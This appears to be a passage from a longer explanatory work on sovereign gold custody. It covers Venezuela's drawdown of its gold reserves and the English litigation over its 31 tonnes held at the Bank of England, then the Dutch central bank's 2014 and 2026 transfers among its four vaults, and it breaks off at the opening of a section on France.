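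### How the gold left again

Chávez died in March 2013, and Nicolás Maduro succeeded him. The price of oil, which earned most of Venezuela's dollars, collapsed in 2014. By late 2015 less than $500 million of the country's $15.35 billion in reserves was liquid, according to a bank's estimate in *Venezuela ready to dump 80 tonnes of gold*, and most of the rest was gold.

Maduro's government first tried to borrow against the gold through swaps. In 2013 the central bank negotiated one with the American bank Goldman Sachs for 1.45 million ounces. Venezuela would have paid 8% interest a year and added more gold if the price fell, while Goldman would have added cash if it rose. The central bank denied that it completed this deal. But in April 2015 it agreed to a similar swap with Citibank and received about $1 billion for 1.4 million ounces (43.5 tonnes), which Dawn valued at almost $1.7 billion.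 The difference protected Citibank against a fall in the gold price.

Manly reports that the Citibank gold was to stay at the Bank of England, so it probably came from the 50 tonnes that Chávez had left there. The bars in Caracas were harder to use because they had lost their "certificate of good delivery" when Chávez took them out of the foreign banks, a source told Reuters in a report carried by Fortune, *Why Venezuela Is in Talks with Deutsche Bank* (2016). The central bank therefore had to send gold back abroad for certification before using it in a swap. About half of the gold in Caracas had never met the London standard, since it consisted of old American bars without individual stamps.

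In a letter in March 2015, Machado asked whether the planned deals would mean sending gold abroad again. Manly could find no public reply. BullionStar found evidence that the central bank was flying gold out of Caracas by early July.

Much of the gold went to Swiss refineries. Customs data in Swissinfo's *Data reveals historic shipments of Venezuelan gold to Switzerland* show that Venezuela sent 127 tonnes there between 2012 and 2016. Revill (2026) counts 113 tonnes from 2013, the year Maduro took office, in *Venezuela under Maduro shipped gold worth $5.2 billion to Switzerland*. Venezuela sold some of this gold and pledged some for loans. Hajdari (2026) reports in *Flight of the bullions* that a large amount ended up in Turkey.

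The BIS carried out seven gold swaps with Venezuela, lasting from a week to a year, but stopped in 2015 because of the risk, according to Reuters' sources. A later swap with Deutsche Bank, worth $1.7 billion, lapsed at the end of 2017, the year Venezuela defaulted on its debts. The World Gold Council's *Central Banks and other institutions* (2018) counts the gold from that swap as a loss to Venezuela's reserves.

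After the default the government kept selling gold, including high-purity bars from the reserve in 2018, El Venezolano News (2019) reported. It still found buyers although Washington had warned them not to buy, according to Diario La Región (2020). Withdrawals from the Caracas vaults sped up again in the second half of 2020, Monitoreamos (2021) reported. *Venezuela gold reserves fell 11% in 2025* (2026) and Diario Primicia's *Reservas de oro en el BCV cerraron primer semestre en 47 toneladas* (2026) give more recent figures.

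| Date | Venezuela's gold reserve | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | 366 t | Banco Central de Venezuela |
| Start of 2019 | 129 t | Diario La Región |
| June 2019 | 102 t | El Venezolano News |
| End of 2020 | 86 t | Monitoreamos |
| End of 2024 | 53 t | *Venezuela gold reserves fell 11% in 2025* |
| June 2026 | 47 t | Diario Primicia |

Of those last 47 tonnes, 31 were in London, where Venezuela could not access them. That leaves about 16 tonnes in Caracas, down from about 315 tonnes at the end of 2012.

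### Whether a foreign vault restrains the owner's government

Some people warned in 2011 that bringing the gold home would be counterproductive, according to PanAm Post (2015). Later events suggest a stronger argument for foreign custody, that it protects a country's reserves from its own rulers. A government needs only its central bank's cooperation to take gold from a vault at home, but to take it from a foreign vault it must send an order that the custodian will accept, which leaves a record outside the country. Maduro's government reportedly took eight tonnes out of the Caracas vault in late February 2019 and another eight in the first week of April, according to Central Banking's *Venezuela removes eight more tonnes of gold from central bank* (2019).

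The order of events counts against this argument, although the tonnages seem to support it. About 95% of the gold in Caracas has gone, while 31 tonnes remain in London. But as long as the Bank of England carried out Venezuela's orders, foreign custody made the gold easier to spend. In 2015 Maduro's government could pledge gold in London without moving it, whereas gold from Caracas had to be flown to a refinery.

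A custodian checks that an order is valid but doesn't judge whether it is wise. The London gold became hard to spend only in 2018, when the Bank of England stopped carrying out Maduro's orders because of a dispute over who governed Venezuela, rather than over how well he managed its reserves. Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026) reported that the country was still asking for the 31 tonnes in August 2026, after Maduro had lost power. Such a restraint can remain even when a country has a good use for the money.

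Maduro's defenders can also reply that a state should spend its reserves in a crisis. According to the central bank's own leaflet, reserves exist to pay for imports, service debt and stabilise the currency. Venezuela had used its gold this way before, giving up nearly 300 tonnes around 1960 to obtain foreign currency. In early 2016 it owed $9.5 billion in debt payments for the year, and its shops were running out of goods. Leaving hundreds of tonnes of gold untouched would then have been hard to justify. The 319 tonnes that left the reserve after 2012 would have been worth about $41 billion at the June 2026 price, but nobody could have counted on the price rising that much.

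The reply works better as a general principle than as a defence of what Maduro did. Much of the money went to delaying a default that came anyway, and an earlier default might have left more gold to pay for food and medicine. The government also gave parliament and the public little chance to judge the deals beforehand. Foreign custody alone would not have fixed either problem. A parliament could require its consent for large withdrawals and have the custodian agree to check for it, but it would have to do so before the crisis, while the government was still willing to accept the limit.

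## Venezuela since 2018: the gold the Bank of England would not release

In 2018 Nicolás Maduro's government asked the Bank of England to hand over gold that Venezuela still kept in London, and the Bank refused. In late October 2026 the gold was still in the Bank's vaults, although Maduro had lost power and the two camps that once fought over the gold had agreed to seek its return together.

### How 31 tonnes came to be in London

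Chávez left about 50 tonnes of gold abroad when he flew the rest home. The central bank later pledged some of its London gold in swaps with banks, which kept the gold pledged for those that expired unpaid, according to a 2018 Reuters report quoted by the security news site OODA Loop. By late 2018, Venezuela's account at the Bank of England held only about 14 tonnes, worth about $550 million.

That December the holding more than doubled to 31 tonnes, worth about $1.3 billion. Venezuela had ended a swap with Deutsche Bank by repaying the money it had borrowed, and so got back the gold it had pledged (Armas and Pons, 2019, *Venezuela gold holdings in Bank of England soar on Deutsche deal*).

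This was an odd time to add gold in London, because the central bank was already trying and failing to take gold out. City A.M.'s *Going for gold* reports that Maduro's officials had decided they could trade the bars with other central banks instead of shipping them home. Letting the swap lapse would have meant losing the pledged gold, as had happened before. But Maduro's government was desperately short of dollars, and it spent some of them recovering gold it was never able to use.

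### The refusals of December 2018 and January 2019

Maduro's government wanted to bring the gold home because it feared that international sanctions would trap it in London. Calixto Ortega, the central bank's president, led a delegation there in December 2018. According to City A.M., the Bank of England at first gave "operational reasons" for not releasing the gold, saying that the necessary insurance and shipping could not be arranged.

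That reason looks weak, since Venezuela had flown 160 tonnes of gold home seven years earlier, though insurers may have become more wary as American sanctions grew. Caracas Chronicles' *Bank of England Blocks Maduro’s Access to Venezuela's Gold Holdings* (2019) instead gives "compliance-related reasons", and IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026) cites rules against money laundering.

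The Bank refused again in January 2019. News agencies reported that it did so at the request of American officials, according to Central Banking's *Bank of England kept gold reserves from Venezuelan government, reports say*. The Bank said it never comments on its customers, so outsiders still don't know whether the reports were true.

Both refusals came before Britain had recognised anyone other than Maduro as president. The Bank later relied in court on the argument that it did not know whose orders to obey, but that can't fully explain these earlier refusals.

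### Two presidents and two central bank boards

The UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) sets out how the rival claims arose. Maduro claimed victory in the May 2018 presidential election, which Britain considered deeply flawed. On 15 January 2019, five days after he was sworn in for a second term, the opposition-controlled National Assembly announced that he had usurped the presidency. It named its own president, Juan Guaidó, as interim president of the country.

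Britain and several EU states gave Maduro eight days to call new elections, but he did not. On 4 February the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced that Britain recognised Guaidó as "constitutional interim President of Venezuela, until credible presidential elections can be held".

The Guaidó statement departed from Britain's policy since 1980 of recognising states but not governments, adopted largely because people mistook recognition for approval. Under that policy, Britain dealt with whoever was in control and let others draw their own conclusions. A minister called the statement a "case specific exception" and justified it by the flawed election and the 3.6 million people who had fled Venezuela.

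Although Britain had recognised Guaidó as interim president, it kept its ambassador in Caracas, let Maduro's ambassador stay in London, and never gave Guaidó's representative diplomatic status.

Guaidó then tried to take control of the state's property abroad. The National Assembly passed a law that let him appoint temporary boards for public bodies, and in July 2019 he used it to appoint a board to represent the central bank abroad. Venezuela's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, declared the appointment void a week later. Ortega's board, which Maduro had appointed, still ran the central bank in Caracas. Both boards claimed to speak for the central bank, and they gave the Bank of England opposite orders.

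### What the English courts decided

Deutsche Bank went to court first. It owed Venezuela's central bank about $120 million from gold swaps and had also received conflicting orders. In May 2019 an English judge appointed receivers (independent managers of disputed property) to hold the money.

Maduro's board sued the Bank of England a year later for breaking its contract by refusing the board's orders. The board asked for a quick trial because it wanted to sell the gold and spend the money on the coronavirus pandemic, but the judge decided to settle the question of the presidency first, according to Law360's *Venezuelan Prez Question Made Priority In $1B Gold Dispute*. The Bank responded by asking the court whose orders it should follow. The judge paused the suit against the Bank and brought the members of both boards into the case to argue against each other.

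Another judge had already asked the foreign secretary whom Britain recognised as Venezuela's head of state and head of government. The Foreign Office replied in March 2020 by quoting Hunt's statement and confirming that it still stood. The next three years of litigation were mostly about the legal consequences of that reply.

In July 2020, Mr Justice Teare ruled in the High Court for Guaidó's board. He applied the "one voice" principle, under which English courts accept the government's word on who is a foreign head of state, so that judges and ministers do not contradict each other. He also applied the act of state doctrine, which stops English courts from judging whether a foreign state's official acts are valid under its own law. He therefore had to treat Guaidó's appointments as valid.

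In October 2020, three Court of Appeal judges overturned this ruling. They accepted that Britain regarded Guaidó as entitled to be president, but thought it might still recognise Maduro as the person actually exercising the president's powers. British governments had drawn that distinction in the 1930s, during the Italian occupation of Ethiopia and the Spanish Civil War. The judges noted that Britain still exchanged ambassadors with Maduro's government, and wanted the Foreign Office to answer further questions.

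In December 2021, five Supreme Court judges unanimously restored the ruling on recognition. Lord Lloyd-Jones wrote that the Foreign Office's reply was clear, and that the Court of Appeal should not have searched Britain's diplomatic conduct for a different meaning. If Britain recognised Guaidó as president, it did not recognise Maduro as such for any purpose. The foreign secretary had joined the case to make the same argument.

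The Supreme Court left Maduro's board one way to win, which was to persuade the English courts to recognise the Venezuelan tribunal's rulings that Guaidó's appointments were void. The act of state doctrine is meant to keep English judges out of another country's internal affairs, but a judge who gives effect to a ruling by that country's own courts is not interfering. The Supreme Court therefore sent the case back to the High Court to decide whether to recognise the rulings.

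But it added that English courts could not give effect to a Venezuelan ruling if its reasoning depended on the view that Guaidó was not president, since that would contradict the British government. Maduro's board therefore needed a ruling that struck down Guaidó's appointments for some other reason, and the tribunal had little reason to issue one, because it did not regard him as president.

In July 2022, Mrs Justice Cockerill rejected the Venezuelan rulings in the High Court. She found that they were based on the position that Guaidó was not president, and that they were not the kind of judgment that binds people outside the country where it is given. She also found them unfair, because the tribunal had neither notified Guaidó's side nor given it a chance to argue, according to the barristers' chambers Twenty Essex. The judge then refused Guaidó's board the formal declarations it sought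 and allowed Maduro's board to appeal, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Permission to appeal granted and relief denied in Venezuela gold dispute* (2022).

In December 2022, before the appeal was heard, the opposition's National Assembly voted to abolish Guaidó's interim presidency but keep his central bank board in place. The British government said it respected the vote and told the court that its 2020 letter no longer reflected its position. Maduro's board argued that this removed the basis of the whole case against it.

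**June 2023, Court of Appeal.** The court disagreed. *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine* (Claypoole, Devendra and Taylor, 2023) explains that the validity of Guaidó's appointments depended on whom Britain recognised when he made them. Britain had recognised him from 4 February 2019 to 5 January 2023, so his appointments from that period remained valid in English law. Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency* says this should reassure financial institutions, because a later change in British policy is unlikely to undo what they did on a recognised president's orders.

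The case went back to the High Court. Britain now recognised neither man, and had not said who had been president since January 2023. Claypoole and colleagues expect that an English court would in that case have to look at the facts itself: who the constitutional government was, how firmly each side controlled the country, what dealings Britain had with each and, in a close case, what other countries thought.

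Such a test would probably have suited Maduro better from the start. If Britain had kept to its usual policy in 2019 and made no statement, the judges would have had to consider who actually governed Venezuela, and even Guaidó's board accepted that Maduro had at least some effective control of the country. But he might still have lost, because judges applying the test also consider whether a government is constitutional.

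Guaidó's board won most of the rulings but never obtained the gold. The litigation also had costs. In July 2023 Deutsche Bank asked to recover, from the money the receivers were holding, much of what it had paid them. Maduro's board objected that sovereign immunity protected the money, but the High Court found in *Deutsche Bank AG, London Branch v Central Bank of Venezuela* (2023) that the central bank had waived that protection in the swap contract.

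### Whether this was a political freeze

In its October 2020 ruling, *Maduro Board v Guaido Board judgment*, the Court of Appeal recorded the Bank of England's position that it made no claim to the gold, took neither side and would follow the court's directions. The Bank had good reason to wait for those directions, because if it had sent the gold to Caracas and a court had later ruled that Guaidó's board was the rightful one, that board could have demanded another 31 tonnes.

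Caracas has always called this an excuse. It said in its lawsuit that the Bank had held up its requests since 2018 without any "sufficient" reason, according to Law360's *Competing Venezuelan Gold Claims Slow €930M BoE Dispute*. A British article supporting the claim, Labour Hub's *Britain’s colonial theft of Venezuela’s gold continues* (2026), describes the refusal as part of an American campaign to cut Venezuela off from its assets abroad, and says the Bank cited American sanctions to justify it.

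The dates weaken the sanctions argument, because the United States did not impose sanctions on Venezuela's central bank itself until 17 April 2019, months after the Bank had refused twice. Still, those earlier refusals are the best evidence for Caracas, because there was no rival board yet and Britain had not recognised Guaidó. The Bank did have a reason to doubt Ortega's authority, since the National Assembly had declared his appointment unconstitutional in June 2018, but this was not among the reasons reported at the time.

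From July 2019 the Bank's legal position was much stronger, because it then had two boards to choose between. By that time the political decision lay with the British government, whose recognition of Guaidó gave his board its standing in English law. A Foreign Office spokesperson said in 2026 that the government was not a party to the case and that the courts and the Bank were independent of it. This is formally correct, but the courts had to accept the government's answer to the main question before them. Earlier that year the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, had told members of parliament that the Bank's decision was based on non-recognition, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela asks UK to release Bank of England gold for earthquake relief*.

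Once the British government had said whom it recognised as Venezuela's president, the Bank could refuse Maduro's orders and the courts had to back the Bank, so the government did not need to order a freeze.

### Why no contract could have prevented it

Venezuela's contract obliged the Bank of England to follow orders from the Venezuelan central bank, but the contract could not settle who had the authority to give those orders. A depositor can negotiate fees, notice periods and inspections with its custodian, but the custodian cannot promise that its government will keep recognising the people who signed the contract.

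A clause sending disputes to private arbitrators would not have solved this either. The Deutsche Bank swaps had such a clause, and the arbitration stalled because it was unclear who was entitled to represent the central bank. A depositor might do better by naming in advance a person or body whose orders would count during a dispute over the government. But an English court might still have to decide whether a later president had validly replaced that person, and so who was president.

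The Afghan central bank had a similar problem in New York after the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. The United States recognised no new Afghan government and blocked about $7 billion that the bank held at the New York Fed. Because the Secretary of State certifies who may give orders for such an account, the New York Fed did not need a court to choose between rivals, and about half of the money went to the Swiss fund without the Taliban's consent. In London, Maduro's board could argue its case up to the Supreme Court, but the gold stayed at the Bank of England. The American procedure is quicker and gives the custodian more certainty, but it leaves a depositor even more dependent on the host government.

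### 2026: two rivals ask for the same gold

American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. Washington was willing to work with her, but Cooper told parliament within days that Britain's position had not changed. On 24 June two earthquakes struck Venezuela, and Rodríguez's government asked for the gold to pay for relief. Rodríguez also appealed to King Charles that year.

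The opposition then stopped resisting and agreed with the interim government on 12 August to "concentrate efforts" on recovering the reserves in London, according to Central Banking's *Venezuela seeks gold return from BoE for earthquake recovery*. The agreement followed two weeks of talks arranged by the United States, Euronews reported. On the day of the agreement, Jorge Rodríguez, head of the National Assembly in Caracas, said the authorities would focus on reconstruction and on getting the gold back. Prices were rising by 20% a month, Reuters reported in *Venezuela looks to UK-held gold reserves for reconstruction as inflation surges* (2026).

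Ramón López, an opposition negotiator, said the assets would pass through US Treasury accounts and that nobody would release them until the government and the opposition had agreed on detailed plans and oversight. In September the Financial Times reported that the two sides were close to a deal to move the gold to the New York Fed, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*. Under the deal, Rodríguez's government would gain legal control of the gold and could borrow against it, including for reconstruction, but could not sell it immediately.

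Under such a deal, Venezuela's access to the gold would depend on America's decision about who governs Venezuela instead of Britain's. That may be sensible for an interim government that Washington accepts, and the opposition may prefer American supervision to none. But if relations worsened, the gold would be in the country that removed Venezuela's last president, and the US Secretary of State could choose who gave instructions for it.

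The agreement in August removed the main practical obstacle, because the Bank of England no longer had to choose between conflicting orders from two boards. The legal obstacle remained. The Bank told Reuters in September that it could do nothing without a further court order, and that the parties would have to go to court and settle their dispute. A judge could probably approve a joint request without deciding who had been president since 2023. The Foreign Office repeated that it supported a democratic transition in Venezuela.

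In October the government and the opposition named six people to press Britain for the gold, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Forms Gold Panel of 6 for London* (2026). On 28 October Delcy Rodríguez said "enough with the excuses" and called the Bank of England's refusal "the theft of our gold", according to Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026). She told the foreign ministry and the attorney general's office to begin the procedures for demanding it back, De La Cruz (2026) reported for Venezuelan state radio in *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*. Her instruction might lead to the court application the Bank had asked for, but a demand addressed to the Bank alone would not be enough.

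### What the gold was worth

The dispute has kept the gold out of use while its price has risen. Estimates of its value in January 2026 range from $3.6 billion, in the IntelliNews report on earthquake relief, to $4.8 billion, in *Britain Continues to Withhold $4.8 Billion of Venezuelan Gold* (2026). At the price the Bundesbank used for its accounts at the end of 2025, 31 tonnes were worth about €3.7 billion, which in dollars falls between the two estimates. *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026) gives the value in late October.

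| Date | Gold in London | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, before the swap ended | about 14 t | $0.55 billion | Armas and Pons |
| January 2019 | 31 t | $1.3 billion | Armas and Pons |
| December 2021 | 31 t | $1.95 billion | UK Supreme Court |
| January 2026 | 31 t | $3.6–4.8 billion | IntelliNews; *Britain Continues to Withhold $4.8 Billion of Venezuelan Gold* |
| August 2026 | 31 t | $4 billion | Reuters |
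| October 2026 | 31 t | $4 billion | Martinez |

If the Bank had released the gold in January 2019, Maduro's government would probably have sold it, as it was selling the gold in Caracas, and received about a third of its 2026 value. The delay therefore left his successors with more money, but only because the price happened to rise, and Venezuela could not use any of it during the pandemic or in the months after the earthquakes. The London gold has also become a larger share of Venezuela's gold reserves. It was about half in 2022, according to the judgment excerpted in Transnational Dispute Management's *Deutsche Bank AG London Branch v Central Bank of Venezuela* (2022), and about two thirds by June 2026.

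## The Netherlands, 2014 and 2026: gold rebalanced among four vaults

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), added to its gold at the Bank of England in 2026, while Venezuela was trying to get its own gold out. DNB owns 612.4 tonnes of gold, worth €72.2 billion at the end of 2025. It keeps the gold in four vaults, one in the Netherlands and the others in London, New York and Ottawa, and moved gold between them in 2014 and 2026. The Dutch distribution is more planned than Germany's, whose gold mostly stayed where trade had left it. In a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Informatieverzoek over de goudvoorraad* (2026), the finance minister, Eelco Heinen, called the distribution a deliberate choice by DNB, based on liquidity, safety and spreading risk.

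The Netherlands has also lost gold that it kept at home. DNB had sent much of its gold abroad before the German invasion of 1940, but the occupiers took about 146 tonnes, of which the Netherlands eventually recovered only 71.8. The historian Arend Jan Boekestijn (2026), in *DNB sorteert voor op een wereld waarin de dollar een minder dominante*, writes that DNB sold some 1,100 tonnes between 1992 and 2008 because gold, unlike bonds, paid no interest. When DNB stopped selling, the debate turned from how much gold to keep to where to keep it.

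### 2014: a fifth of the gold shipped home

Until 2014 the Dutch central bank kept 51% of its gold in New York, 20% in Ottawa, 18% in London and 11% in Amsterdam, according to Central Banking's *Netherlands Bank moves 122.5 tonnes of gold from New York to Amsterdam*. That November it announced that it had moved 122.5 tonnes, a fifth of its reserve, from New York to Amsterdam. Each city then held 31%, while the shares in Ottawa and London stayed the same. The gold came by ship after months of secret preparation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch bring 120 tonnes of gold back to Amsterdam from New York* (2014).

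DNB wanted a more balanced division of its gold. It also hoped that keeping a larger share at home would have "a positive confidence effect with the public", according to the statement quoted in Fox News' *Dutch central bank moves 122 tons of gold reserves from New York*.

The Bundesbank had given much the same reason a year earlier, but German auditors had criticised it for lacking the kind of checks that DNB made. Early in 2014 the Dutch finance minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DNB physically checked its gold at home every year and visited one of its foreign custodians each year, in rotation. The latest checks had found no discrepancies.

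The shipment also helps to settle the argument about Germany's slow timetable, since the New York Fed could evidently release gold faster than the Bundesbank was collecting it. DNB took 122.5 tonnes out of New York in one operation, while the Bundesbank had received only 90 tonnes from there by the end of 2014.

DNB's home vault is no longer in Amsterdam. In 2023 the bank moved the gold it stores in the Netherlands, 14,166 bars and 1,006 boxes of coins, to a new building at a defence ministry site in Zeist, according to DutchNews.nl's *Central bank moves 200 tonnes of gold bars and coins to Zeist* (2023).

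### 2026: 86 tonnes moved to London

On 2 September 2026, DNB (2026) announced that it had moved about 86 tonnes of gold from New York and Ottawa to London between March and August. That was more than a quarter of the roughly 313 tonnes it had kept in North America. The tonnages in the table are calculated from DNB's percentages.

| Vault | Before the 2014 move | Before the 2026 move | After the 2026 move |
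|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (Zeist since 2023) | 11% | 30.8% (189 t) | 30.8% (189 t) |
| London | 18% | 18.1% (111 t) | 32.1% (197 t) |
| New York | 51% | 31.3% (192 t) | 18.5% (113 t) |
| Ottawa | 20% | 19.7% (121 t) | 18.5% (113 t) |

About 78 of the 86 tonnes came from New York and only seven or so from Ottawa.

None of this increased the amount of gold held in the Netherlands, although several members of parliament wanted the New York gold brought home. DNB chose London because it considers gold at the Bank of England, where every bar meets the London standard, the easiest in the world to trade. It says it could not use its gold in New York and Ottawa as quickly or directly in a crisis. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, made the same case in 2025, saying that anyone who wants to trade gold "really need[s] to have it in London". The Yarrawonga Chronicle's *Crisis preparedness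 Dutch bank moves tonnes of gold* quotes both Bailey and Carsten Menke of the Swiss bank Julius Baer, who found DNB's explanation credible.

Gold in Zeist is beyond the reach of foreign governments but slower to sell, especially during a war. Before the announcement, the Wynia's Week column *Nederland bezit voor 80 miljard euro goud* mocked this way of thinking, saying that DNB apparently found a Russian invasion of western Europe more credible than Donald Trump taking Dutch gold hostage. The worry about invasion seems less silly given that the Netherlands has lost gold to an occupier before.

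DNB keeps gold for an extreme crisis, and its governor, Olaf Sleijpen, expects never to need it. How easily DNB can trade the gold would matter only in such a crisis. The columnist also asked why a bank that manages its gold passively, and has not traded any for decades, should care about ease of trading, but years without a sale are a poor argument against keeping the gold easy to trade.

### Selling in one city, shipping from another

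DNB used two methods. One was to sell about 59 tonnes in New York and buy the same amount in London. This avoided transport, and the new bars all met the London standard. However, between the sale and the purchase the owner holds money instead of gold. A government can freeze that money, and if the gold price rises before the purchase, the owner can buy back less.

In the other method, DNB shipped more than 27 tonnes from the United States and Canada to Zeist, then sent a similar quantity of standard bars from Zeist to London. If it had sent the North American bars straight to London, it would have had to recast any that fell short of the standard, but in Zeist they could stay as they were. The home share in the table does not change because roughly 2,000 bars arrived in Zeist and as many left.

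DNB says the quality of its reserves improved as a result. Only the sale and repurchase can have improved it, because the shipments just moved existing bars between vaults. The shipments probably left Zeist with more bars that London would not accept.

DNB did not say how the bars crossed the Atlantic, according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard, *Dutch central bank shifts billions in gold to London in 'preparedness' move* (2026). The bank's announcement also gives no cost, but Germany paid about €11,400 for each tonne it brought home. At that rate, the two legs of the Dutch shipment would have cost around €600,000, though insurance was probably more expensive in 2026 because a tonne of gold was worth more than three times as much as during the German transfers.

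By dividing the job between two methods, DNB reduced the damage if either went wrong. It also wanted experience with both, in case it has to move gold in a crisis that rules one out. A war at sea or a refusal by insurers could stop a shipment but leave a sale possible. If dollar payments broke down, or no official buyer wanted gold in New York, DNB might still be able to charter a plane. Practice also saves time, as the Bundesbank's slow first year in New York suggests.

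As with Germany's gold, neither method would work after an American freeze, so the practice helps only if DNB sees the crisis coming.

### A parliament that did not know

Van Houwelingen, a member of parliament for the right-wing party Forum voor Democratie, had suggested a trial of this kind before the transfers became public. In January 2026 he asked whether American threats towards Greenland made it wise to bring the New York gold home. Heinen replied that this was for DNB to decide, and that DNB had good agreements with the United States, Canada and Britain (Van Houwelingen and Heinen 2026, *Vraag van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD) aan de Minister van Financiën*). Van Houwelingen then proposed bringing back a small part to test whether the Americans could be trusted. Heinen repeated his answer in March (Van Houwelingen and Heinen 2026, *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD) aan de Minister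 van Financiën*).

By then the finance ministry had known about DNB's plan for three months. Dutch law requires DNB to consult the minister before changing its internal guidelines on gold, and DNB began that consultation on 8 December 2025, according to a memo to Heinen, *Informeren Tweede Kamer relocatie goudvoorraad DNB* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

The debate continued while the gold was being moved. On 4 March, Van Houwelingen tabled a motion to bring all the New York gold home. Heinen advised against it and offered members a confidential briefing instead, according to Tweede Kamer's *Eurogroep/Ecofin-Raad d.d. 9-10 maart 2026* (2026). In April, after France had sold its gold in New York, another member of Van Houwelingen's party asked whether the Dutch distribution still made sense. A majority requested a letter instead of a debate, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Nota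 informatieverzoek over de goudvoorraad n.a.v. regeling van werkzaamheden 7 april jl* (2026).

In his letter of 4 May, Heinen gave the old shares as current, with 31% in New York, although DNB had begun the transfers in March. He added that DNB might at some point decide to move part of the gold. A month later, when DNB was already moving gold out of New York in two different ways, Van Dijck (2026), in *Motie van het lid Tony van Dijck*, asked the government to investigate how the country could get its gold out of the city and what stood in the way.

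The ministry's explanation is that managing the gold is among the vital interests of the state. DNB briefed members of parliament confidentially on the morning of 2 September, three hours before its press release. Secrecy avoided the risk that an announcement would alert thieves, move prices or bring pressure from Washington. Germany, which published its plan in advance, had to explain every slow year. But the Dutch parliament spent months discussing a distribution that was already changing, and had no chance to question the choice of London.

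### What a freeze would block, before and after

The table shows how much gold DNB would be unable to use in a freeze, at end-2025 prices, depending on which governments imposed it.

| Governments freezing the gold | Before the 2026 move | After the 2026 move |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.3% (€22.6 billion) | 18.5% (€13.4 billion) |
| Britain | 18.1% (€13.1 billion) | 32.1% (€23.2 billion) |
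| Canada | 19.7% (€14.2 billion) | 18.5% (€13.4 billion) |
| United States and Canada | 51.0% (€36.8 billion) | 37.0% (€26.7 billion) |
| United States and Britain | 49.4% (€35.7 billion) | 50.6% (€36.5 billion) |
| All three | 69.1% (€49.9 billion) | 69.1% (€49.9 billion) |

The 2014 move did much more than the 2026 move to limit the worst case. It cut the largest share of the reserve that any one foreign government could freeze from 51% to 31%. After the 2026 move, the British government could freeze the most, at 32%.

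DNB calls the new distribution more balanced, which is true if North America counts as one place, since shares of 51%, 31% and 18% became 37%, 31% and 32%. Counted by custodian, it is no more even than before, because DNB still has about a third of its gold in each of two vaults and just under a fifth in each of the other two. Which count is better depends on the danger. A war that closed the Atlantic to shipping would cut DNB off from both New York and Ottawa, but if the United States froze the gold it holds, the Canadian government would not have to do the same.

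The move also gave little protection against a joint refusal, in which several custodians deny access at the same time for a common reason. The United States and Britain together could still block half of the gold. If Canada joined them, DNB would be left with the 31% in Zeist, as before. To have access to more in that case, DNB would have needed to keep more gold at home.

The totals are calculated as if every government were equally likely to order a freeze, but DNB may not believe that. It moved nearly all of the gold from American to British control, which lowered its expected loss from a freeze if it considers Britain less likely than the United States to impose one. If it considers the two equally likely to do so, the benefit of the move must come from tradability.

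### Tradability or distrust of Washington

DNB insists that it has "excellent relationships" with the New York Fed and the Bank of Canada, according to Central Banking's *DNB moves North America-held gold, citing ‘geopolitical unrest’*. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch central bank moves gold out of US and Canada*, reports that DNB has repeatedly warned about Dutch reliance on the United States since Trump returned to office, but says it does not fear that the Americans will seize the gold.

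Others saw the move as a sign of distrust in the United States. Paul Donovan, an economist at the Swiss bank UBS, described DNB as rushing for the exit with as much gold as it could carry and called the signals about trust in the United States "quite dramatic" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *As U.S. Treasury intervened in the bond market*). Boekestijn reports DNB's position that distrust was not the primary reason, and reads this as a diplomatic way of saying that DNB does not trust Trump.

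Donovan exaggerates. DNB took about six months and left nearly 60% of its New York gold there. It had approached the ministry in early December, so it was not reacting to the Greenland threats that Van Houwelingen cited in January. The Netherlands has also kept most of its foreign currency in dollars, and a bank expecting an American freeze would presumably have reduced those first.

But tradability does not fully explain DNB's choices. London was already the centre of the gold trade in 2014, when DNB moved gold from New York to the Netherlands. DNB's view of the world has changed since then, and it now refers to growing geopolitical unrest. Tradability also does not explain why DNB took about eleven times as much gold from New York as from Ottawa. DNB describes both as slower places to use gold, and its own sale of 59 tonnes shows that it could find a buyer in New York. A bank interested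 only in speed might have taken more from Ottawa. An innocent explanation is that New York held more to begin with and DNB wanted equal shares in the two cities.

The internal papers might settle the matter, but they are secret. In January 2026 someone requested all of DNB's correspondence since 2015 about the future of its gold in New York. DNB refused in its *Besluit op uw Woo-verzoek over Goudvoorraad* (2026), saying that the law forbids it to publish information about managing the reserves.

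On the available evidence, DNB probably does not expect the United States to take its gold, but it no longer wants to keep its largest foreign holding there. DNB may still trust the New York Fed, which would have to obey an American freeze whatever it thought of DNB.

### More gold in London

The Bank of England's refusal to release Venezuela's gold shows that London has political risks too. That dispute came to depend on whom Britain recognised as president, and Britain is very unlikely to doubt who governs the Netherlands. DNB seems more likely to lose the use of its gold in London because Britain freezes it alongside an American freeze, or because the city is attacked.

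Tradability gives DNB some protection against a freeze it sees coming, because it could sell its London gold the same day. It would then need a safe place for the proceeds, and other central banks might also be selling in a crisis severe enough to make DNB sell. DNB could also try to bring the bars home. It has now taken gold out of New York twice, but neither relocation removed any from London.

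## France, 2025–2026: gold sold in New York and bought back in Europe

France had already finished a larger sale and repurchase when the Dutch central bank (DNB) began moving gold to London. Between July 2025 and January 2026, France's central bank, the Banque de France, sold the 129 tonnes of gold it still had in New York and bought the same amount in Europe. It stored the new bars in Paris, whereas DNB left its own in London. France no longer has any gold in the United States (Saillofest, 2026, *Les pays européens retirent leur or des États-Unis*).

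### What de Gaulle left in New York

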